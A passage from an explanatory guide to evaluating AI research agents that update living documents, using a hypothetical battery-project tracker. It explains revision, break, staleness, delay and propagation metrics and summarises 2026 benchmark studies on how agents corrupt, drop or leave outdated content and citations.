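| Correctly revised | Yes | A claim that fits the new facts |
| Wrongly revised | Yes | A changed claim that is still incorrect |
| Left stale | Yes | The old claim |
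| Added | Does not apply | A claim with no counterpart in the old version |

If Dogwood's status appears in both the table and the prose, it counts as two claims, because a reader may see only one of them. Claims that were wrong from the start, such as Birch's 350 MW, belong with the claims that should change.

A model may split the same paragraph into claims differently on two occasions, which makes some unchanged claims look dropped or added. Running the whole procedure on two identical copies of Version 1 shows how often this happens, since every claim should come out as kept. An evaluator can instead split only the old version and ask an LLM judge whether the new text supports, contradicts or omits each claim. This removes the matching step, but finding added claims then requires a separate pass.

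### Rewording, merged claims and deletions

A reworded claim counts as kept if the old and new statements each imply the other. "Cedar has a capacity of 250 MW" and "the 250 MW Cedar battery" pass this test. "Elm may open in 2029" and "Elm will open in 2029" fail it, although they differ by only one word. Changing the Cedar claim to "Cedar has more than 200 MW" also fails, because the old claim implies the new one but the new one doesn't give the exact figure. The simplest rule is to count lost precision as a wrong alteration unless the agent was told to use rounder numbers.

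Agents often merge sentences. If an agent merges two sentences about Alder and Birch into "Alder and Birch have 400 and 350 MW", the new version keeps both capacities. If it merges them into "the two largest batteries have 750 MW between them", the new version drops two claims and adds one.

Deleting a claim is sometimes the correct revision. "Dogwood is the largest battery under construction" has no true replacement once Dogwood opens, because nothing else in the table is under construction. The answer key should accept deletion here. Deleting the capacity total would be wrong, since readers still need that figure. An agent with a length limit has to cut something, so the evaluator should mark in advance which claims the agent may cut. Deciding afterwards makes it tempting to excuse whatever the agent removed.

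Old figures can also stay in the document as history. "In January, 1,000 MW was in operation" is still true in February, so an agent that writes this next to the new total has revised the claim correctly.

### The tracker's February update

Suppose that Dogwood's opening affects eight of the 40 claims in Version 1. Three are in the table: Dogwood's status, the total in operation and Cedar's rank. The other five are in the prose: Dogwood's status again, the number of batteries operating (three), the capacity under construction (300 MW), the share of the 2030 target already reached (67%) and the amount still needed to reach it (500 MW).

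The agent corrects both statements of Dogwood's status, the total, the number of batteries and the capacity under construction. It changes the share of the target to 77% instead of 87%, and leaves Cedar's rank and the missing 500 MW as they were. It keeps 29 of the 32 claims that should not change, but changes Birch's opening year from 2022 to 2023 and removes two claims about Elm's developer and site.

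Correct revision rate = correctly revised / claims that should change = 5/8 = 62.5%

Break rate = (wrongly altered + dropped) / claims that should stay = 3/32 = 9.4%

A claim-level similarity score would be the share of old claims that reappear unchanged. In this example it is 31/40, or 77.5%, and two of those 31 claims are stale. A second agent that revised all eight affected claims correctly but dropped one of the other 32 would also score 31/40, although its correct revision rate would be 100% and its break rate 3%. An agent that returned January's text unchanged would get a perfect score, as it would with text overlap.

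Combining both kinds of good outcome into one score doesn't help much. The first agent scores 34 out of 40, or 85%, but an agent that did nothing would score 80%, because most claims in a monthly tracker should stay the same.

In a chain, the February errors become part of March's starting point. The agent now has six claims to repair, two of which no longer appear in the text. If the evaluator compares March only with February, those two aren't counted, and a document that has permanently lost them looks stable. The evaluator should therefore also compare each version with the correct document for that month. One claim out of eight changes the correct revision rate by 12.5 points, so the evaluator can learn little from a single update without pooling it with others.

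### Revisions at a user's request

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, used a test called Mr Dre to measure directly how much research agents break when they revise a report. Five deep research agents wrote reports on 266 questions and then revised them. Each question had a rubric listing the points that experts thought a good report should cover, averaging between 13 and 26 points depending on the dataset. An LLM judge scored every point 0, 0.5 or 1 before and after the revision.

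The agents received one of three kinds of feedback. For content feedback, the researchers chose a point missing from the report and had a language model phrase it as a user's request. Format feedback asked for changes in presentation, such as a glossary or more bullet points, that should not change the content. For self-reflection, the researchers told the agent only to reflect on its report and revise it.

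Two rates describe the result:

Incorporation rate = requested points fully covered after the revision / requested points

Break rate = points whose score fell / points that scored above 0 before the revision

For format feedback, the judge decides whether the agent followed the request. A point that falls from 1 to 0.5 counts as broken, just like one that disappears.

| Agent | Content requests incorporated | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, self-reflection |
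|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents nearly always did what the user asked, but in doing so they damaged about three in ten of the points they had already covered. Four of the five agents covered less of the rubric after a content request than before it. Even format requests lowered coverage for every agent. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, and the revised article was missing a paragraph.

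Citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that their sources support, also fell by 10 to 17 points for OpenAI's agent after content feedback. The average number of supported claims in its reports dropped from about 21 to 11. Perplexity's agent did worst under self-reflection, losing 56 to 67 points, largely because 68% of its revised reports had no citations. DR Tulu lost only 4 to 6 points after content feedback, so an agent can revise a report without heavy damage to its citations.

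### What happened over several rounds

Chen and colleagues continued to a fourth version on 75 of the questions, making a new content request each time. Three agents gradually improved their coverage, while Perplexity's and Tongyi's made little progress or got worse. The researchers compared each agent with an ideal one that met every request and broke nothing. By the fourth version, the agents trailed this ideal by 9% (OpenAI) to 26% (Perplexity). At each revision, they still broke roughly 20% to 30% of covered points.

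Users had specifically requested some of the lost points in earlier rounds. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests in the second version, but the fourth version satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far, even though the earlier ones were still in the agent's input. For a living document, the equivalent check is whether February's correction of Dogwood's status is still there in May.

Asking for several changes at once lowered the break rate. The reason is unclear, but the result somewhat supports collecting a month's news into one update instead of revising the document after every story.

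The researchers also tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a plan of specific local edits and told the agent to make no others. In the second, a separate model with a search tool revised the report in the agent's place.

| Content feedback | OpenAI: break rate | OpenAI: change in citation faithfulness | DR Tulu: break rate | DR Tulu: change in citation faithfulness |
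|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.6% | −22.2 points | 25.6% | −4.1 points |
| Edit plan | 16.1% | −26.3 points | 14.1% | +1.3 points |
| Separate reviser | 10.7% | −30.4 points | 9.5% | −8.4 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither remedy solves the problem. That is fair for citations, which the separate reviser made worse for both agents, and for format requests, where break rates barely changed. But after content requests, the edit plan cut break rates by about 45% and the separate reviser by more than 60%, a substantial gain from such simple measures. Both remedies still had a model write out the entire report, so it is unclear how much of the remaining damage comes from the rewriting.

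The break rates look fairly reliable. Two authors checked 60 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 96%. However, they drew the sample from points that the judge had marked as broken, so they could not have found breaks that the judge missed.

The results are harder to apply to updating, because users' requests prompted these revisions, whereas new events prompt changes to a tracker. Users told the agent what was missing, so an incorporation rate above 90% is no reason to expect that an agent will find and revise 90% of its stale claims. The break rate probably applies better to updating, because both tasks require the agent to leave the rest of the document alone. But a rubric point is broader than an atomic claim. A report can give the wrong opening year for Birch and still meet a rubric point on covering the country's main projects. The 31% average is therefore not comparable with the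 tracker's 3/32.

The agents were also fairly weak by current standards, and LangChain's agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. When OpenAI's stronger o3 agent was tried on ten questions, the break rate after content feedback was 19%, but that is too few questions to show how much a better model helps.

### Twenty edits that should cancel out

Mr Dre stops at the fourth version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) follows documents through 20 edits, using a method that needs no answer key. Each edit in its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original ledger.

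Ten such round trips in a row make 20 interactions. Each starts from whatever the last one produced, in a fresh session with no memory of earlier steps, much like the scheduled runs of a tracker. The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity from 0 to 1, reported here as a percentage.

The similarity function works much like claim matching. For each of 52 kinds of document, from recipes to crystallography files, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the contents and compares them item by item. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. They built these programs because general similarity scores and LLM judges matched the actual damage only loosely.

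The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, along with related files that the model should ignore. All 19 models lost content. These are seven of them:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
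| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The average loss was 50% across all the models and 25% for the top three. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a test of one or two updates can miss a large difference between models. When Laban and colleagues extended the series to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 continued to decline, though more slowly, and ended at 59%.

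Most of the damage came in sudden drops. The researchers called a round trip a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points, and such failures made up 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had at least one. An evaluator who tests GPT-5.4 with only one run could easily get one of the 45% without a critical failure and conclude that the agent is safe.

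Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly corrupted it. In the two Claude models tested, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the loss. A wrong number in a table row that still looks complete is harder to spot than a missing row, which is a reason to report wrongly altered claims separately from dropped ones, even though both count towards the break rate.

Most models handled Python code almost without loss but did worse on natural-language text. With GPT-5.4, 1,000-token documents kept 91% of their content after 20 interactions, while 10,000-token documents kept 60%. A tracker that grows every month may therefore become harder to maintain.

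### Is undoing an edit like updating a document?

The 25% loss is not an estimate of what a tracker would lose over 20 months, because many of the edits in DELEGATE-52 transform the whole document, such as converting every amount in a ledger to euros. Dogwood's opening, by contrast, affects only eight of the 40 claims. A tracker update also brings in outside facts, and no instruction reverses it, so the test covers only half of the task, which is preserving existing content.

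A side experiment by Laban and colleagues suggests that a tracker would lose less content than the documents in their main test, which cycles through different kinds of edits. When GPT-5.4 repeated the same edit and its reversal ten times, 87% of the content survived, compared with 67% for varied edits on the same documents. Monthly updates to one tracker are closer to the repetitive case, although the news differs each time.

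A model that ignored every instruction would score 100% under this method. An LLM judge found that the models attempted at least part of the edit in 94% of steps, but in one step out of six they attempted only part of it. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

Another objection is that the models had no dedicated command for editing part of a file. In the main test, they wrote out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python code, and all four did worse with them, by 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. In a Hacker News thread about the study, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison argued that reading a file and writing it back is still a full rewrite. Coding agents usually have a command that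 replaces one exact piece of text and leaves the rest of the file untouched. The models could have done the same with Python, but GPT-5.4 wrote files out in full about as often as it used code, and the older GPT-4.1 wrote them out far more often.

Willison's point seems right, and it matters more for a tracker than for this benchmark, because a replacement command helps a great deal when eight claims have to change but little when every line does. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the research team's reply to the debate, describes the benchmark as a stress test and accepts that its tool set-up does not represent production systems. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, but gives no measurements of how much.

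### Newer models and better set-ups

Models have improved quickly on this test. In the study, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with 14.7%, and the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 finished with 71.5%. Current models probably lose less than the ones in the table.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DOCOPS*, tested the later GPT-5.5 on 210 tasks with spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and Word documents. A program checks each result for the requested change and for damage to specified parts that should have stayed the same. The set-up made an enormous difference:

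| Set-up | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of document tools | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| Command line | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with document-handling guides | 66.2% | 67.1% |

Moving from the fixed tools to Codex raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 53 points, while moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 within Codex raised it by one point. This supports the complaint about DELEGATE-52's basic tools. It also means an evaluator can learn little from a result for "GPT-5.5" without a description of the software it ran in.

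Even the best combination failed a third of the tasks. A pass requires both the right change and an undamaged document, so the failure rate doesn't show how often agents damaged documents, but Jiang and colleagues list destructive editing as one of the three main causes of failure. For example, agents flattened structured objects into plain text or broke formulas and tables. Each task was a single job, so the benchmark doesn't show whether such damage builds up over a chain of jobs.

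### Changing only the affected passages

A model that rewrites a document has to reproduce every word that should stay the same, and it can get any of them wrong. If the model patches the document instead, it writes only the new text and its location, and ordinary software copies everything else unchanged from the old version.

Specifying the location of an edit is difficult. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), which proposes a new patching method, points out that searching for surrounding text is ambiguous when the same words occur more than once.

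The tracker lists "300 MW" both as Dogwood's capacity and as the capacity under construction. A patch that searches for "300 MW" to change the second figure to zero could change the first instead, so the tracker would show Dogwood's capacity as zero. The method in *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) avoids the search by having the model point directly to a position in the text.

Patches can also fail to apply. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) includes a test on 64 sentence-level edits from Wikipedia, which scores how many of the required edits a model makes and how much of the other text it preserves. A small model trained to find and replace exact strings preserved a lot of text, mainly because its replacements took effect in only 10.9% of the examples. That failure rate can't be generalized to large commercial agents, but the pattern is still worth watching for, because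 a failed patch leaves a stale claim in place without raising the break rate. An evaluator should save the log of failed patches with each version.

Comparisons of small models show a similar trade-off. In *Reviser* (2026), models of 100 and 300 million parameters that wrote only edits beat models of the same size that rewrote the text, by 7.2 and 4.5 points on a general editing test. The lead came from tasks that called for more neutral wording, where the rewriting models changed text they should have kept. Part of this advantage came from changing less, since copying the input unchanged scored 69.1 on those tasks, slightly above the 68.7 scored by the better of the two edit-only models. The rewriting models were better at correcting grammar, which often requires many small changes.

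Software can check each patch before accepting it. *PatchWrite* (2026) does this for AI-drafted scientific papers, making one small edit at a time and undoing any that fails an automated check. In a test of 192 jobs, a gap in the instructions initially caused a quarter of them to end without an accepted patch. Better instructions removed these failures, but some accepted patches still didn't fully fix the fault. The share that did fell from 93.75% to 84.9%.

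Other systems work with whole sections. *ScaffoldAgent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a report as an outline with evidence attached to each section. When a user sends a follow-up instruction, the agent identifies the affected sections, searches for new evidence and rewrites them, and leaves the others unchanged. Any errors it introduces are therefore confined to the sections it selects. If it rewrites the tracker's section on projects but overlooks the introduction, the introduction is undamaged but still gives Cedar's old rank.

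For the tracker, the evaluator can compare patching with a full rewrite by running February's update both ways, starting from the same January version and using the same documents. Patching should lower the break rate. It could also lower the correct revision rate if the agent misses any of the eight affected claims, so the evaluator needs both figures.

Patching also makes the comparison less work. Text that no patch has touched needs no matching, so the evaluator only has to check the claims in the patched passages and any others on the list of expected changes. The evaluator should still read the sentence after each patch, because the patch can change its meaning. If a patch inserts a sentence about Dogwood just before "It is the largest battery in the country", "It" now refers to Dogwood, and the old sentence becomes false even though its wording is unchanged.

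## Checking that new facts arrive on time and reach every passage they affect

Comparing two versions claim by claim shows whether an update revised the right claims, but not how long readers had to rely on the old ones. To measure that delay, an evaluator needs to know when each fact changed. The comparison also requires a complete list of the passages each event affects, including any that don't mention it.

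### When a fact became true, when it was published and when it was recorded

Suppose Elm's developer cancels the project on 3 August and announces this on 20 August. The agent records the cancellation in the tracker's 1 September update.

Database designers have long distinguished two of these dates: valid time, when a fact is true, and transaction time, when a system records it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) uses the same terms. An evaluator of research agents also needs the publication date, because an agent can't record a fact before it is public.

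Delay = date recorded − date published = 12 days

Total lag = date recorded − date the fact became true = 29 days

The total lag matters to readers, but the agent can shorten only the delay. Even the 12-day delay here comes from the monthly schedule, since no update ran between 20 August and 1 September. It is therefore useful to also count missed updates, which are updates that ran after publication but didn't record the fact. There are none in this example, but if the agent had first mentioned the cancellation on 1 November, the delay would have been 73 days, with two missed updates.

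A fact that the agent never records has no delay to measure, so an agent can lower its average delay by ignoring difficult facts. A better measure is the share of all expected facts that the agent recorded at the first opportunity, the share it recorded after one missed update, and so on.

Someone has to decide which facts to expect. In *Streaming Knowledge Compilation*, Huerta (2026) does this for a company wiki with a size limit. The system counts a news item as important if the company's share price then fluctuates more than twice as much as the average company's over five trading days. A battery tracker has no such signal, so the evaluator has to rely on the expert's list of each month's changes.

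### The share of stale claims

For any date d,

Stale share = claims in the document that were true when written but are false on d / all claims in the document on d

When Dogwood opened, eight of the tracker's 40 claims (20%) became stale. The flawed February update described earlier left two of 38 claims (5%) stale. Measuring only after each update would miss the 20%, so the evaluator should also measure just before each update.

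That update also introduced two claims that had never been true: the 77% share of the target and Birch's new opening year. More frequent checking would reduce stale claims but would not prevent mistakes like these.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) separates the two kinds of error automatically. It simulates a company's records of users, software licences, prices and contracts, and logs every change with its date. When an agent answers a question wrongly, the benchmark checks the answer against the records from the day the agent's data was last refreshed. If the answer was correct on that day, the benchmark classes it as stale.

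With scheduled refreshes, the agent gave 4 stale answers to 180 questions after 28 days. Without them it gave 45, of which 20 involved prices and 25 involved users or licences. None involved contract terms because contracts rarely changed, even though that data was 29 days old. The risk of a stale answer depends on both how often the agent checks a fact and how often the fact changes. For the tracker, this suggests checking unfinished projects every month and Alder's opening year much less often. The experiment used one model and synthetic data, so its error counts don't apply to research reports.

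Some changes never appear in the news. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) had agents repeat tasks such as paying a friend, and altered the underlying data halfway through without telling them. Accuracy fell from 83% to 18% for an agent that reused remembered solutions, but only from 81% to 71% for one that first checked whether the facts behind each solution were still true. An agent without memory scored 69% after the change.

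In a planted test of the tracker, evaluators could remove Elm from the grid operator's register without any announcement. An agent that only searches for news would miss the removal. In a live run, evaluators can use the saved copies of the register to find the two updates between which the entry disappeared. This is usually precise enough to calculate the delay.

### How TREC scored late, repeated and irrelevant updates

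Evaluators penalised delay a decade before research agents appeared. TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had a temporal summarization track from 2013 to 2015. Systems read a dated stream of web pages about an event, such as an earthquake, and issued short updates. Assessors listed the facts the updates should contain and dated each fact from the edit history of the event's Wikipedia article.

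A fact that a system reported x hours late earned

credit = 1 − (2/π) × arctan(x/a)

where a is the delay at which half the credit remains. For a monthly tracker, a could be 30 days. A fact would then keep about 80% of its credit after 10 days, 50% after 30 and 20% after 90.

The track used this credit to calculate two scores, the average credit per update issued and the credit earned across all the listed facts. Repeated and irrelevant updates earned nothing, so they lowered the average. A system that immediately issued every sentence it found would cover many facts but have a low average. Waiting for confirmation would avoid bad updates but lose credit for lateness. The track combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which favoured systems that did reasonably well on both.

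TREC's systems added updates but never revised old ones, so the scoring did not penalize stale sentences. An evaluator of living documents has to check for those separately.

### The dependency test

To test whether a new fact reaches every passage it affects, the evaluator lists the passages that rest on a fact, changes the fact, and counts how many of them the agent revises correctly. Elm's cancellation affects at least four:

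| Passage | Before | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Project table | Elm: planned | Elm: cancelled |
| Summary | The country can reach its target if Elm opens by 2030 | The remaining projects are too small to reach the target |
| List of risks | Elm may open late | No new project has replaced Elm's 500 MW |
| Section on developers | The company's second battery is due in 2029 | The company has no battery planned |

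Propagation rate = dependent passages correctly revised / dependent passages

An agent that revises only the table and the summary scores 2/4, or 50%. This score is the correct revision rate from the comparison of versions, calculated for a single event. Calculating it separately for each event shows whether the agent missed some events entirely or noticed every event but updated only some of the passages each one affected.

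A text search for "Elm" won't find the sentence about the company's second battery, so the person making the list should check whether each sentence could still be true if the project were cancelled. A second person can make a separate list to catch omissions. The list should also include a few passages that mention Elm but should stay the same, such as the date of its planning permission. Otherwise, an agent could score well by rewriting every sentence with "Elm" in it.

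*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested a document-editing system that maps which passages refer to or rely on others. The system gives the model the passages connected to a requested edit and checks the result for broken links. In one example, an editor strengthens a theorem in a paper on hotel pricing, and six other passages then need updating, including ones in the proof, the case study and the discussion.

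Across 1,900 test cases and six models, LEDGER averaged 76% consistency, compared with 57% for models that received the full document without the dependency map. However, those models could edit only the targeted section, so they could not repair passages elsewhere. In a fairer comparison, LEDGER itself ran without the map and selected passages by similarity of topic, which lowered its consistency to 62%.

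Unlike most research on outdated facts, this evidence is about documents, but it covers only part of the problem. The programs that scored consistency checked cross-references, key terms and section numbering. A list of risks still based on Elm opening could pass all three checks. Wang and colleagues' results support giving an agent a map of dependencies, but they don't show how many of a changed fact's consequences agents usually miss.

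### Contradictions within one version

If an agent updates the table but not the list of risks, the new version contradicts itself. An evaluator can find such contradictions without an answer key, which is especially helpful in a live run. Checking every pair of claims takes many comparisons (40 claims form 780 pairs), but an LLM judge can start with pairs about the same project or total.

Two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same thing, at the same time, under the same definition. For example, a figure for approved capacity is compatible with a lower figure for capacity in operation. The tracker can also report that two sources disagree without making an error, as long as it attributes each figure to its source.

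A document can have few contradictions and still be out of date. An agent that misses Elm's cancellation produces a consistent document in which all four passages are stale. An agent that revises only two of them produces a more current document with more contradictions. The number of contradictions is useful for finding passages to repair, but when it is used as a score, it should be reported with the propagation rate.

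### Statements with no date

A reader who sees "Elm is the largest planned battery" can't tell whether the agent confirmed it last week or last year. The evaluator can calculate what share of the claims that might change have an "as of" date. A single date at the top of the document can cover all of them, but only if the agent checked them all. If the September version is dated "as of 1 September" but the agent's log records that it last opened Cedar's source in March, the date is false for Cedar.

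A claim with a relative date can become false even if nothing happens to its subject. "Dogwood opened last month" is false after a month, and "due next year" is false the following January. An agent should therefore correct these claims even in a null update, when it should leave all others alone. The simplest solution is to use calendar dates in the starting document and count any relative date the agent introduces as an error.

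### Recognising an outdated fact without acting on it

An agent may detect that a fact has changed and still write as if it hadn't. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 invented conversation histories between a user and an assistant. In each, a later remark implies that an earlier fact no longer holds. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

The researchers asked three questions about each history. The first was whether the old fact still held. The second was a request that assumed it did, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan for the week, whose answer depended on the new situation. In half of the histories, the later remark was about the same attribute as the old fact, and in the other half it affected the old fact indirectly, as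 the broken leg does.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect effect | Qwen3.5-27B, same attribute | Qwen3.5-27B, indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% | 76% | 42% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 39% | 23% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among the unaided models, at 55.2%. It usually identified an outdated fact when asked, but usually complied with a request that assumed the fact was still true.

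Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable caution. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be travelling. News about a battery project is usually more explicit than that, and newer models may also do better.

Chao and colleagues tested an agent's memory, so their percentages do not predict how often an agent will leave a document out of date. But an old version of a report contains many assumptions like the ones in their requests. A good test is to wait until Elm has been cancelled and then tell the agent to "update the section on Elm's construction schedule". Asking it separately whether Elm is still going ahead shows whether a failure comes from missing the news or from not applying it.

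The results also suggest that one problem is identifying which stored facts need an update. When new evidence arrived, the memory system LightMem retrieved the old fact among its top three entries in 60.5% of cases, but it identified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. A prototype that decides, as each new fact arrives, which older ones still hold raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it scored only 32% and 43% on the ordinary requests, so the model still often failed to use the new facts.

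### Facts that change several times

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced OAKS, which asks a model the same set of questions after every 2,000 tokens of a long text, giving it the text so far each time. One part of OAKS uses synthetic stories and the other uses 39 novels. The correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average.

The best scores among 14 models were 66% on the synthetic stories and 77% on the novels. For some models, Kim and colleagues also divided the errors into three kinds. A model might be late to find a new answer, lose the answer after finding it, or never find it before it changed again. On the synthetic stories, the shares of all answers were:

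| Answer | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.8% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Late | 5.4% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Lost after being correct | 26.5% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Never found | 30.3% | 15.1% | 7.0% |

Gemma and GPT-OSS had almost the same accuracy, but their errors differed. Gemma never found twice as many answers as GPT-OSS, which more often found the answer and then lost it. Lateness was the smallest source of error for all three models. A delay measure that stops at the first correct version would miss most of the errors, so an evaluator should keep checking a fact after the agent has recorded it.

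Models also changed their answers in 43% of the intervals in which the truth stayed the same, measured across six model settings. However, about a quarter of those changes corrected an earlier mistake.

OAKS tests models that read a stream but don't maintain a document. An agent updating a tracker starts from last month's answer, which should reduce random switching but could also make errors last longer. The three error categories still apply to a tracker. If Elm's status is wrong for two versions after the cancellation, right for the next five and wrong again for three, it is late in 20% of the versions and lost in 30%.

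### Four ways that an agent's memory declines

In *AgingBench*, a test of long-running agents, the researchers separate forms of decline that a single accuracy score would combine. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, gave ten memory systems 50 sessions of conversation and compared their answers with a dated record of the facts. These are the results for three systems, all running on GPT-6 Luna:

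| Kind of decline | Measure | Consolidating memory | Self-managed notes | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Share of facts missing from memory at the end | 97% | 9% | 0% |
| Interference | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | 17 points | 3 points | 22 points |
| Revision | Share of changed facts answered with the wrong version | 4% | 6% | 85% |
| Maintenance | Extra share of stored facts lost after another model takes over the memory | −1% | 18% | 0% |

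A memory system that consolidates repeatedly rewrites its contents to fit a size limit. It rarely gave an outdated value but lost nearly all the facts in the sample. MemoryOS lost none of them, but when a fact had changed, it usually answered with an old value. An agent that condenses its tracker every month risks losing facts, while one that keeps appending news risks reporting outdated ones.

No system was best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues emphasise, but the gaps depend heavily on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, consolidating memory lost an extra 64% of its stored facts after another model took over. With Claude Haiku 5.5, self-managed notes declined by no more than 4% on any measure.

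The scores come from direct questions about an agent's memory. Accuracy fell when agents instead had to use the same facts in a task, such as drafting an email to the user's gym. Agents also had difficulty working out values from a series of changes, such as how often something had changed, even with the whole history available.

### When a newer fact should replace an older one

Many memory systems could avoid outdated answers by retiring a fact when a newer one replaces it. Yadav stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Elm, status, planned). When a fact arrives with the same subject and relation but a different value, such as (Elm, status, cancelled), the system gives the old fact an end date and keeps it as history.

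A sentence-similarity score can't replace this rule. In Yadav's sample, contradictory statements scored slightly higher on average for similarity to the original (0.81) than restatements did (0.80). A harmless rewording may alter many more words than changing "planned" to "cancelled" does.

In four small tests of changes to software, such as renamed functions and new version numbers, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases when the model had to answer. With the rule, this fell to between 0% and 3%.

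These tests suited the rule because each fact had a single value, the wording was otherwise identical, and the later statement was always right. The ordinary retrieval systems had no information about which statement came later. On messier text, the share of facts the system could extract correctly fell from about 97% to 44%. Yadav also develops MemStrata, the product that uses the rule. In AgingBench, self-managed notes had a low revision error, which suggests that a strong model can often handle replacement without a fixed rule.

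For a living document, the rule fails in several situations that an evaluator can plant:

- **Corrections to past data.** In April, the agent reads the November filing that gives Birch 330 MW. If the system uses the order of arrival, as in Yadav's tests, it records a fall from 350 MW in April instead of a correction. Order of arrival can also bring Elm back to life if the agent finds a May article about the planned project in September.
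- **Disputed facts.** Two credible sources disagree about Cedar's capacity. The rule keeps whichever figure the agent reads last, but the tracker should report both until better evidence settles the matter.
- **Later but worse sources.** A blog post from October still describes Elm as going ahead. Comparing publication dates doesn't help because the post really is newer than the developer's announcement. The agent has to consider how the blogger could know.

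The rule also misses consequences for other subjects. It doesn't match Elm's new status to the sentence about the company's second battery, and Singh and colleagues point out that replacing a fact doesn't update a total calculated earlier. A replacement rule is therefore best used to flag possible changes. The agent still has to decide which fact to believe, and the dependency test checks whether it has applied that decision throughout the document.

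## Checking that citations still support the claims

After Elm's cancellation, an agent can correct all four affected passages and still leave the old press release cited beside one of them. A reader who follows that link will read that Elm is still planned. The evaluator therefore has to check the citations separately from the claims.

### From a working address to the exact claim

The evaluator first checks whether the link opens, then whether the page is on the right subject, and finally whether it supports the exact claim. Each check takes more work than the last. Software can test a link, and an LLM judge can usually recognise a page's subject from its opening lines, but judging whether the page supports the claim requires finding the relevant passage.

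When a citation fails, the link often works and the source is on the right topic, but the source doesn't support the specific claim. Suppose the tracker cites the grid operator's annual report for the Cedar battery's 250 MW capacity. The link works and the report covers the country's batteries, but it lists only those above 300 MW, so it can't support that figure.

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a citation supports a claim leaves out useful distinctions. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, the judge can label a citation as supporting the claim, supporting part of it, contradicting it, or providing too little material to tell. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. The judge separately uses other evidence to assess whether the claim is true, but may not count that evidence in the citation's favor. In a living document, the evaluator can use the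 two verdicts to determine whether to fix the claim or only its citation.

A sentence can overstate the evidence as a whole even when several citations each support part of it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent collects supporting passages from all the cited pages, and another looks for passages that limit or contradict the conclusion. A judge then scores the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. In the tracker, the sentence "new batteries open on schedule" could cite pages about Alder and Birch while a third cited page reports a two-year delay at Cedar.

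### Two formulas and a worked example

The Mr Dre test of report revision, by Chen and colleagues, uses two measures:

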